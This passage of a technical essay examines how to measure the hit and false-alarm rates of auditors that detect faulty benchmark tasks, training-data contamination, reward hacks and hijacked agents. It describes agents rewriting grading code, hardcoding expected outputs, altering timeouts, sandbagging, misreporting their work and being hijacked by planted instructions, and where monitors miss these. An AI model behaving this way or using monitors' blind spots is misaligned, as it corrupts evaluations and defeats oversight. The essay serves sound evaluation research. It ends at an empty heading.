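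| ABA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 (67%) | Repairs proposed by the maintainers |

The ScienceAgentBench results are weak evidence about detection probability, because Tu and colleagues found the 12 defects with their own method, and the list leaves out any defect that the method can't detect. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics questions, is a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 questions that Tu and colleagues audited. The same model's detection rate was 54% on these 17 questions, compared with 83% on ScienceAgentBench.

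Wang and colleagues compared their findings with a list of Terminal-Bench repairs that the maintainers had developed without seeing those findings. The list is not fully independent, though, because it became Terminal-Bench 2.1, which Buchanan and colleagues report their own language-model workflow helped to produce. That workflow newly discovered 14 of the 28 tasks in the final release that needed repair. The list therefore probably contains too many defects of the kind that language models notice, and 67% may be too high for defects in general.

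Combining models detects more issues but produces more findings to review. The best single BenchGuard model produced 66 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks and matched 13 expert issues. All five models together matched 20 but produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Of the 383, 272 matched no expert issue even partially. Tu and colleagues sorted these in less than an hour and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, which formed five distinct groups after they removed duplicates. The rest included warnings about scoring, debatable scientific choices and minor requests for clarification.

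Some of the unmatched findings were real faults that the experts had missed. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the expert revision hadn't addressed it. Such findings count as false alarms when compared with the experts' list, so the share of findings that match the list understates precision.

### How many findings are right?

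Measuring precision directly requires people to check the findings. Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of ABA's major issues from 12 widely used benchmarks and judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. For 30 minor issues, the figures were 63% and 83%. Trajectory mode was more precise, with 92% of 25 major issues in SWE-bench Verified (a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source projects) fully correct.

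On Terminal-Bench 2, ABA flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' repairs did not change. Wang and colleagues examined seven of these tasks, on which ABA had made 11 findings, and judged eight of the findings correct.

These checks cover only flagged tasks, so they don't give a false-alarm rate, but we can roughly estimate one for Terminal-Bench. Proposed repairs covered 22 of its 89 tasks, leaving 67, of which 11 were flagged. If all 11 flags were wrong and the other 56 tasks were sound, the false-alarm rate f would be 11/67, or 16%. The true rate is probably lower, since most of the findings that Wang and colleagues checked were right.

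Agreement between auditors is a poor substitute for such checks. Two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, agreed on the main defect category of the Terminal-Bench tasks with a κ of 0.80, but two models can share a mistaken idea of what a task requires. Buchanan and colleagues therefore treat agreement as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

### An audit in which people read every task

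Buchanan and colleagues also ran their workflow on 34 tasks drawn at random from a draft of Harbor-Index, which draws on 29 benchmarks. The Harbor team then reviewed all 34 by hand, including those the workflow had not flagged, so this audit can be used to estimate both the detection probability d and the false-alarm rate. A list of known defects gives only d, and a check of the flagged tasks gives only precision.

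The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12. They also found three defects that it had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdict varied between runs, and a question with two plausible correct answers. If each of these affected one task, the counts are 12 hits, 3 misses, 2 false alarms and 17 correct rejections:

d = 12 / (12 + 3) = 0.80

f = 2 / (2 + 17) = 0.11

Two further bugs, both in shared grading code, complicate the count. They affected 13 tasks, which overlapped with tasks already flagged for other reasons. Assuming all 13 were in the sample, at least one was not among the 12 tasks whose flags were confirmed. If that task was unflagged, d falls to 12/16, or 0.75. With four such tasks, d falls to 12/19, or 0.63. If it was instead one of the two tasks whose flags reviewers had rejected, the workflow flagged a defective task for the wrong reason, and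 whoever counts the results must decide whether that is a hit.

The workflow's results were less favourable when measured against the Terminal-Bench release, with a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1%. Since 28 of the 89 tasks were repaired, these percentages imply that the workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 were repaired and 15 were not. The false-alarm rate is therefore 15/61, or about 25%. The detection probability may be inflated because the workflow was used to help decide what to repair, and some of the 15 apparent false alarms may be faults that the maintainers left alone. Buchanan and colleagues regard the figures as a measure of agreement with the release, not as a test of independent discovery.

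### Confirming a defect by running it

An auditor who suspects a grader is faulty can often prove it. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks on solutions whose correctness they already knew. They were building a tool that writes graders automatically and needed reliable official verdicts to compare it with.

A sound grader must accept the reference solution and reject an empty attempt. It should also reject a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed, and accept a harmless variation, such as the reference solution with an extra read-only query. If a verdict differs from the expected one, a person decides whether the grader or the test solution is at fault. Each confirmed grader fault comes with an example that anyone can rerun.

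On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, 89 of the 146 tasks tested passed all these checks. In another 33, the grader accepted at least one near miss. In the remaining 24, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. Of those 24 tasks, 23 had no other check, so the empty attempt received full marks.

Human judgment is still necessary because an altered solution isn't always wrong. For 33 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of the reference results by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 44. Of these, 34 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other 10 revealed faults in six tasks. A detector that flagged the grader whenever it accepted an altered result would have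 had a precision of 10/44, or 23%. On the science tasks of TB-Science, its precision would have been 5/46, or 11%.

The researchers combined execution with a language-model auditor to check Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task. The auditor reported 723 findings on 82 tasks. A second model tried to refute each one and discarded it if there was any doubt, which left 158. The researchers turned 70 of those into test solutions and ran them. Of these tests, 36 confirmed the fault, 2 refuted it, 1 failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not get full marks in the researchers' environment. Of the 38 conclusive tests, 95% confirmed the finding. One grader, for instance, checked a survival analysis by searching the script for five text patterns, and it accepted a version in which random numbers replaced the survival times.

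That high precision applies only to the findings left after the second model discarded 78% of them. Nobody knows how many of the discarded findings were real faults, so the detection probability is unknown. Running a grader also shows only that it fails on a particular solution, so a grader that passes every test may still fail on a solution nobody thought to build.

Mutation testing, a related method from programming, measures how much a grader misses. A program introduces many small faults into a correct solution and counts how many the tests catch. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) created 4,008 such faults in the reference solutions of their Python benchmark, and the hidden tests used for grading caught 2,999 (75%). As a detector of wrong programs, the grader therefore has a d of at least 0.75, and possibly more, because some of the changes don't affect what the program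 does. The method doesn't measure f, the share of correct programs that the tests reject.

### How common faulty tasks are

Faulty tasks are common even in benchmarks that experts have reviewed. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks and then discarding more than two thirds of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a later finding that 26 of the 500 remaining tasks had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

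More tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions than tests that accepted incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks where such faults were likely, so that share does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have this fault.

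OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as the replacement. Months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

The next table gives the precision that an illustrative detector with d = 0.67 and f = 0.10 would have at several measured prevalences. The value of d is ABA's result on Terminal-Bench, and the value of f is close to the false-alarm rate in the Harbor-Index sample.

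| Benchmark and auditor | Faulty tasks | Precision at that prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | at least 16% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Pro (OpenAI) | about 30% | 74% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Buchanan and colleagues) | 28 of 89 (31%) | 75% |
| Agents' Last Exam (Zhang and colleagues) | 27 of 82 (33%) | 77% |
| τ²-bench, two domains (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 of 146 (39%) | 81% |
| CodeAssay before repair (Siddeeq and colleagues) | 87 of 138 (63%) | 92% |

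The auditors defined faults differently. The CodeAssay count includes tests whose only fault was that they accepted a wrong solution constructed by the reviewer, whereas OpenAI's count for SWE-bench Verified covers tests that reject correct work. The shares are also hard to compare with the results of an automated audit. ABA flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, but that figure includes false alarms. If the 73% precision from the hand-checked sample held for all those tasks, about 19% of them would be correctly flagged, and the total share of faulty tasks would also include those that ABA missed.

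A mediocre detector is useful when the problem it looks for is common. SWE-Bench Pro's public set has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. If 30% of those are faulty, the detector would flag about 147 of the 219 faulty tasks and 51 of the 512 sound ones, so roughly three in four flags would be right. If the same detection probability and false-alarm rate applied to a kind of cheating that occurs in 2% of runs, only 12% of flags would be right.

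About 72 of the 533 tasks that the detector did not flag (14%) are faulty, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a task is sound. This supports Tu and colleagues' decision to prioritize finding defects over precision in such audits.

Once the maintainers have fixed the 147 faulty tasks that the detector found, the prevalence of faulty tasks drops to about 10%. A second detector with the same detection and false-alarm rates would then have a precision of only 42%. That figure assumes that the remaining faults are no harder to find than the first ones, but they probably are, because the first detector missed them.

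### Contaminated training data

A sound task can still give a misleading result if the model saw the answer during training. Evaluators who have access to the training data can search it for the test material. Otherwise, they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour or from what they know about the tasks' origin.

To check the origin of their tasks, Siddeeq and colleagues compared each one with the 1,138 tasks in two older Python benchmarks, using a measure of character overlap with a threshold of 0.70. The highest similarity was 0.48 for task descriptions and 0.64 for solutions, so the check flagged nothing. They note that it finds copied wording but could miss a paraphrase, and that the result doesn't show whether a task is in any model's training data.

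A model's ability to reproduce hidden material is more direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce original human-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified. A model is very unlikely to match a long fix with arbitrary variable names by chance, so a test that uses such fixes can have a low false-alarm rate. A match on a one-line fix that any programmer would write is weak evidence. Failure to reproduce the text doesn't rule out contamination either, since training on a solution can help a model even if it can't recite it.

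Membership inference is meant to detect weaker traces of contamination. It uses the probability that a model assigns to each word of a text, which tends to be higher for text from its training data. A simple score is the average log-probability of all the words. Another score averages only the least probable words, because text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words with very low probability.

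Predictable texts also score highly, whether or not the model has seen them. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting a second model's score, provided that the second model hasn't seen the text and otherwise finds it about as predictable. Test results can also mislead if the "seen" texts are old and the "unseen" ones were written after the model's training ended. The detector may then succeed by recognising changes in topic or style, in which case its measured false-alarm rate won't hold for old texts that the model never saw.

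A detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most seen texts at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. At f = 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.6 detects only about 2.5% of the seen texts. With an AUROC of 0.7 it detects about 6%, and with 0.9 about 30%. An accusation that a particular test question was in the training data would normally need an f of 1% or lower, so published results should include d at f = 1%.

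Weak evidence about single questions can add up over a whole benchmark. For example, the detector with an AUROC of 0.6 can score 100 benchmark questions and 100 comparable questions that were never published. If the model has seen all the benchmark questions and the scores are independent, a test that compares the two average scores with f = 1% detects the difference about 58% of the time. With 400 questions in each group, it does so more than 99% of the time. This works only if the two groups would have had the same average score without contamination, so benchmark developers should ideally set aside the unpublished questions at random before release.

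Such a test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no contamination. If the test's assumptions hold and the evaluator flags only results with p ≤ 0.01, then f is at most 1%. As with the test for below-chance scores, evaluators know this bound in advance, but it doesn't set a minimum for d.

The order of the questions in a published file offers another way to obtain a p-value. A model that has never seen the file should have no preference for its order over any other, if the order is arbitrary. The evaluator calculates the probability that the model assigns to the file as published, then repeats this for m random shuffles. If k shuffles score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

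p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which occurs when the published order scores better than every shuffle. An uncontaminated model has at most a 1% chance of producing this result.

The guarantee fails if the order is not arbitrary. Many files list questions from easy to hard or group them by topic, and a model may assign such an order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Detection fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training or collected them one at a time from different websites. The model may then have learned every answer without assigning a higher probability to the published order, so d is no higher than f. The evaluator also needs the model's probabilities for a given text, which developers of closed models may not provide.

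Evaluators who test many benchmarks have to lower the p-value threshold. With 20 independent tests at p ≤ 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when no benchmark is contaminated. Dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.0025, keeps that chance below 5%, but the order test then needs at least 399 shuffles per benchmark.

Finally, an evaluator can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, allows this comparison because it continually adds new contest problems. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 old problems and 55 of 100 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard and the model uncontaminated, a gap at least this large in favour of the old problems would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. But if the new problems are harder, and this alone causes a true difference of 15 percentage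 points, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% will flag an uncontaminated model about 70% of the time. The evaluator can check whether the new problems are harder by giving both sets to a model whose training ended before either appeared.

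## Why report the rates separately for each kind and severity of defect?

A detector rarely catches every class of defect equally well, so a single detection probability is an average over whatever defects the test set contains. Suppose a detector catches 99% of runs in which the model tampered with the grader and 70% of runs in which it hardcoded the expected answers. On a test set where tampering makes up 90% of the defects and hardcoding 10%, the detection probability is

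d = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.96

With 30% tampering and 70% hardcoding, the same detector at the same threshold has a d of 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79, so it misses 21% of defects instead of 4%.

Readers need the rate for each class to repeat this calculation with the shares they expect in their own evaluation, and they can't recover those rates from the 96% alone. The mix of defects in a published test set is also a poor guide to the mix elsewhere, because it depends on which defects were easy to collect. METR's MALT set has about 15 times as many prompted sandbagging runs as natural reward hacks, so a pooled d over both would be close to the rate for sandbagging.

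### Reward hacking across several datasets

The effect is visible in *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts parts of eleven public reward-hacking datasets into one format. The paper tests six language models as detectors on 5,021 items from six of the datasets. Each item is a task prompt with a model's response, which can be a short answer or a long transcript with tool calls. About half the items are reward hacks. The detector gives a probability from 0 to 100 that the item is a reward hack, and a score of 50 or more counts as a flag.

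| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per source | Accuracy | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

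Qwen has the highest pooled AUROC, but Gemini has the highest average per-source AUROC. A pooled AUROC compares every hack with every sound item, including items from different datasets, so a detector scores higher for ranking an obvious hack in one dataset above a plainly harmless answer in another. That doesn't help an evaluator who has to find hacks among similar runs.

The next table shows accuracy by category. The third column gives the range across Qwen, Gemini and the two Llama models, which were the four strongest detectors that covered all six sources.

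| Category | Items | Four strongest detectors | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering, such as rewriting the grading code | 334 | 98–100% | 58% |
| Style gaming, such as padding an answer with words the scoring rule counts | 2,261 | 91–95% | 66% |
| Deception about what the model did | 407 | 90–92% | 90% |
| Evaluation gaming, such as hardcoding expected outputs | 1,976 | 79–92% | 86% |
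| Environment exploitation, such as changing a timeout so that a test passes | 43 | 54–72% | 79% |

Only 43 items, less than 1% of the total, involve environment exploitation, so a detector that got them all wrong would lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. With so few items, the figures for this category are only rough estimates. The detectors' results on reward tampering are near-perfect, but all 334 items come from one dataset, built around an arithmetic game in which the agent can rewrite the test file. The detectors might do worse on tampering that looks different.

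These are accuracies, which combine misses and false alarms. Half of the reward-tampering items are sound, so GPT-5 Nano's 58% could mean that it caught every hack and flagged 84% of the sound items, or that it caught only 16% of the hacks and flagged no sound items. The first is closer to its behaviour elsewhere, but the category table doesn't show which is correct.

Quan and colleagues also compared the two datasets of multi-turn tool use, MALT and TRACE, with the other four. The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, while GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate. The published accuracies, class shares and differences are enough to work out approximate values of d and f for each group:

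| Detector | d, other sources | d, MALT and TRACE | f, other sources | f, MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 94% | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 94% | 66% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 65% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 55% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 88% | 73% | 42% | 7% |

Every detector missed more hacks in the tool-use transcripts. Three of the four strongest also raised slightly fewer false alarms there, so their loss of accuracy came entirely from misses. GPT-5 Nano appeared to improve because its false-alarm rate fell by much more than its detection probability, which dropped 15 points.

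The comparison doesn't show that tool use itself causes the misses, because MALT and TRACE also differ from the other datasets in length, types of hack and labelling method. The true gap for long runs may be larger, because Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 MALT items.

An average can hide a decline on one dataset as well as a weakness. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895. AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset of realistic hacks, but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks with an exploitable scoring rule. An evaluator whose runs resembled those tasks would have done better with the untrained model.

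### Sound items have classes too

The false-alarm rate is also an average over the sound items in the test set. In a test of AI agents, these include honest successes, honest failures and runs that look defective but aren't, such as one where the agent edits a test file because the task asked it to repair the tests. The rate can differ widely between these groups. With one prompt, Kezendirane's small monitor flagged 57% of honest failures.

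The table below gives invented rates for one detector and applies them to an easy test, where most runs succeed, and a hard one, where most fail.

| Class of sound run | f | Share in easy test | Share in hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 2% | 80% | 20% |
| Honest failure | 10% | 18% | 70% |
| Behaviour resembling a defect | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| All sound runs | | f = 4.0% | f = 10.4% |

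If 2% of runs are defective and the detection probability d is 0.8, precision is 29% on the easy test and 14% on the hard one. The false-alarm rate can also differ between two models on the same test. The weaker model fails more often, so this detector would flag more of its runs even if neither model ever cheated.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect in a related field. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the detectors check the record of the agent's tool calls for signs of this. One detector was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which used the choice of tools and features such as run length. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacked runs in the training data. It caught 77% of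 those in the test data, with an AUROC of 0.879.

Its false-alarm rate depended on the kind of sound run. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and 38.7% of "hard negatives", the usual term for sound items that are easy to mistake for defective ones. The precision at a prevalence of 2% follows from these rates:

| Sound runs in the calculation | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign runs only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
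| Mix in the test set (27% hard negatives) | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

The choice of sound runs alone changes precision by a factor of three. If all the sound runs were ordinary, prevalence would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to cut precision as much.

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as sound. The same detector flagged 21.8% of attacks in which the agent encountered the planted instructions but the hijack failed. These flags are false alarms if the evaluator is looking for successful hijacks, but hits if the evaluator is looking for attempts. The evaluator has to make the same decision about failed guesses of the secret string on Cybench.

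Using a capable language model as the detector doesn't remove the problem. Abbasi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the prompt of AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, and ran it on two benchmarks. It caught 88% of hijacked runs on the first and 87% on the second, but it also flagged 3.8% of sound runs on the first and 31.3% on the second. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 32% on the first benchmark and 5% on the second. They recommend reporting the false-alarm rate for each class of sound run, the detection rate for each pattern of attack, and the mix of sound runs behind every precision figure.

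### Severity and the detection curve

Two defects of the same kind can differ greatly in severity. For a single run, an evaluator can measure severity as the difference between the reported score and the corrected one. For a fault in a benchmark, severity is how much the overall score changes once the fault is fixed. If a decision depends on the score, it also matters how close the score is to the cutoff. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 20% on a test of dangerous skills. A defect that lowers a score from 21% to 19% reverses the decision, while one that lowers it from 7% to 5% doesn't affect it.

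Classifying a defect does not replace measuring its severity. Quan and colleagues warn that their categories are not a scale of severity, and their labels record only whether an item is a hack. For example, a model may gain nothing from tampering with a grader but owe its whole score to a hardcoded answer.

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts for cracks solved a similar reporting problem by treating d as a function of crack size. In nondestructive testing, which leaves the part usable, inspectors examine specimens with cracks of known sizes and record which ones they find. An analyst then assumes an equation for the curve of d against crack size, estimates its parameters from the results and calculates a confidence limit, according to AFGROW, a source on crack growth. The US Air Force prefers this to testing a single crack size because the whole curve is more useful. The standard guide is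 the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009).

For data that consist of hits and misses, a common choice of equation is the logistic curve. With s as the severity of a defect, it is

d(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βs))

The parameter β determines how steeply detection rises with severity, and α sets the detection probability at zero severity. Suppose severity s is the change in a benchmark score in percentage points, and the estimates are α = −1 and β = 0.4. The detector then catches 35% of defects that shift the score by one point, 73% at five points and 90% at eight.

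Inspectors often summarise the curve by a single flaw size, a90/95. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* defines it as the size for which there is 95% confidence that the detection probability is 90%. The equivalent for an evaluation would be the smallest change in score that a detector reliably catches. An evaluator could compare that number with the distance between a model's score and a cutoff. If the model is three points below the cutoff and the detector is reliable only for shifts of eight points or more, the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the model is really below the cutoff.

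A detection curve is meaningful only for a fixed threshold, as ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, notes. Otherwise, an inspector could raise the whole curve by flagging more parts, so the false-alarm rate has to be reported with it. According to a talk by Prosser (2023), NASA's requirements for new inspection methods include a study of at least ten inspectors, with a reliably detected flaw size and a false-call rate for each, the rate preferably being no more than 1%. NASA also has a method for testing a single flaw size, and its guidance gives a standard requirement of 29 flawed specimens.

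### Severe defects can be harder to detect

A severe evaluation defect isn't necessarily easier to detect than a minor one, because severity depends on how much the defect affects the score, while detection depends on the traces it leaves. With cracks, the two are linked, since a larger crack is more dangerous and usually produces a stronger signal.

Some severe defects leave almost no trace, such as one wrong digit in an answer key, which can reverse a task's result for every model that attempts it. The sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues' testers missed is another example. Other defects are conspicuous but harmless, such as a hundred wrong guesses at a secret string.

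More severe defects can also be easier to detect, because an implausibly large jump in a score attracts attention. The detection rate may therefore rise with severity, fall, or do both, depending on the class of defect. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so evaluators should plot the share of defects detected in several bands of severity and fit an equation only if its shape matches the plot. They also need a separate curve for each class, because a pooled curve could rise or fall just because the mix of classes changes with severity.

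If severe defects are harder to find, the ordinary detection probability makes a detector look better than it is. For example, a benchmark might have eight minor defects that each raise a model's score by half a point, and two severe ones that each raise it by five points. A detector that catches 95% of minor defects and 40% of severe ones finds 8.4 of the ten on average, so d is 84%. But the ten defects inflate the score by 14 points in total, and repairing the ones the detector finds removes only 7.8 points on average, or 56% of the inflation.

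### Planting defects of known kind and severity

Many defects occur naturally too rarely to fill every class and severity band. Researchers can fill the gaps by planting defects. They take a sound item, introduce a fault of a known kind, and keep a version without the fault as a control. They then run the detector on both versions, measuring d on the faulty ones and f on the controls.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built a set of 637 such pairs called PA-Fault from recorded runs of a personal-assistant agent, with 49 pairs for each of 13 families of faults. In one family, they deleted a successful tool call from the transcript and kept it in the control. In another, they changed a value stored in the environment so it no longer matched what the agent had reported. Because both versions come from the same run, a detector can't succeed by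 recognising a topic or style common among faulty runs.

Their own detector, Sauron, looks for evidence in both the transcript and the final state of the environment, and checks each claim against its source. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, it had a d of 0.97 and an f of 0.02. The table compares it with three other tools, using d − f as a summary. A mismatch means the stored value differs from the reported one, and a silent write failure means a tool reported saving a value that is missing from the final state.

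| Detector | d | f | d − f, all families | d − f, mismatch | d − f, silent write failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Autorubric with full transcript | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.20 |
| Gandalf with full transcript | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Archipelago | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Autorubric did respectably overall, but its score of −0.94 on mismatches means it missed at least 94% of the faulty versions and flagged at least 94% of the controls. It cannot inspect the stored values. Archipelago, which compares snapshots of the environment from before and after the run, did perfectly on silent write failures and poorly on most other families. Sauron's lowest score was 0.69, on reordering, in which a tool call appears after the agent's final reply. Autorubric scored 1.00 on that family.

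PA-Fault makes detection easier than it would be in practice. For each pair, the detector receives one criterion that describes the behaviour to check, such as whether a particular call succeeded, so it doesn't have to work out what might be wrong. Sanayei and colleagues also discarded runs in which the evidence was ambiguous. On TRAIL, a set of real agent errors that people had annotated, Sauron located 73% of the errors in one part and 43% in the other. These percentages aren't directly comparable with d, but they suggest that real errors are harder to find.

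One family in PA-Fault tests something closer to an honest failure. An outside service returns an error, and the agent meets the criterion if it attempted the action. The correct verdict is to accept both the altered and the unaltered run, so "detection" in this family means that the tool didn't flag the altered run. The reported d of 0.97 is therefore the share of altered runs that received a correct verdict, not the share that were flagged.

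PA-Fault doesn't vary the severity of its faults, but *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026), a particle physics paper, does. It planted eight classes of fault in simulated signals to test software that monitors an experiment's sensors. Each class has a range of severities, including some faults deliberately too subtle to find. For added noise, the amplitude ranged from 1.2 to 5 times the normal level. The paper plots a separate detection curve for each class because severity measured as noise and severity measured as delay can't share an axis.

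The test compared fixed rules with a machine-learning monitor on 2,720 faulty examples and 80 clean controls. Neither flagged a control, but 80 controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

| Fault class | Examples | Fixed rules, d | Machine learning, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead channel | 160 | 54% | 100% |
| Steady noise | 400 | 57% | 94% |
| Bursts of noise | 320 | 59% | 88% |
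| Shift in gain | 640 | 62% | 45% |
| Clipped pulses | 240 | 0% | 56% |
| Repeated pulses | 320 | 0% | 30% |
| Reduced light | 320 | 0% | 22% |
| Delayed pulses | 320 | 0% | 21% |
| All | 2,720 | 33% | 54% |

The machine-learning monitor looks better overall, but the rules catch more shifts in gain because they check the affected quantity directly. The rules catch none of the four faults with zero detection rates, however severe the fault. No rule checks the quantities those faults change, so catching them would require a new rule; lowering the thresholds or waiting for a worse fault wouldn't help. The pooled figures also depend on how many examples of each class Benslama planted and how many were subtle.

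Evaluators could plant graded defects in the same way. In Kezendirane's task, an agent that has finished three of six orders can remove one, two or three unfinished orders from its list. This raises its visible score from 3/6 to 3/5, 3/4 or 3/3, so the severities are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. To test an audit of answer keys, an evaluator could corrupt 1%, 5% or 20% of the answers. Each faulty version needs a control given the same processing, or the detector may respond to traces of the editing.

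In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) require a planted fault to pass five tests: it must correspond to a documented kind of failure; it must not be easy to find by looking only for traces of how it was planted; faulty and clean runs must otherwise be similar; the labels must not depend on any detector; and people must confirm that the fault is real. Their first set of planted faults failed because each edit broke a regular pattern in the data, and a simple check for the broken pattern found every fault. A second set removed that marker, but the evidence was too weak to show whether it passed three of the five tests. People have not yet confirmed the faults in either set, so Zhao and colleagues don't use either as evidence of how well detectors work.

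A test of whether an agent has permissions it doesn't need contained a similar shortcut. In one of its six data sources, the permission that the task required always came first in the list. A rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary permissions without a false alarm. Pooling the six sources would have hidden this, because the rule's perfect result on one source would have raised the overall score only modestly.

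Even a well-made set of planted defects measures d only for the kinds of defect it contains. Benslama points out that real equipment fails in ways that nobody modelled, and that no synthetic test can put a limit on how many of those failures a monitor will miss. He recommends adding each newly observed kind of failure to the set and measuring the detectors again. For an AI evaluation, that means turning every defect a reviewer finds by chance into a new class of planted examples, and reporting the rate for that class separately from the start.

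## How uncertain are the measured rates, and how many examples are needed?

Splitting results by class and severity leaves fewer examples to estimate each rate. In the Harbor-Index audit, the 80% estimate for d comes from only 15 faulty tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 93%. The 11% estimate for f comes from only 19 sound tasks, and its interval runs from 3% to 31%. If many evaluators repeated the audit on new random samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

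### Intervals for a proportion

The textbook 95% interval for an observed share p in n items is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It is unreliable when counts are small. One of Kezendirane's monitors flagged 1 of 35 honest failures, for which the formula gives a range from −2.7% to 8.4%, although a false-alarm rate can't be negative. If the monitor had flagged none, the interval would have had zero width, wrongly implying certainty that f was zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that even with 100 items, these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

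The Wilson interval contains every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends, with z = 1.96, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 1 false alarm in 35, p is 0.0286 and z²/n is 0.110. The centre of the interval is (0.0286 + 0.0549)/1.110 = 0.075 and the half-width is 0.0778/1.110 = 0.070, so the interval runs from 0.5% to 14.5%.

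The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. For one false alarm in 35, it runs from 0.07% to 14.9%. The upper end is the true rate at which the probability of one or fewer false alarms is 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of one or more is 2.5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are usually wider than 95% coverage requires.

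Bowyer and colleagues generally prefer the Wilson interval for this reason. Arawjo (2026) also recommends it for yes-or-no data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, based on simulations with 15 to 100 items. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval.

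### What small counts do to precision

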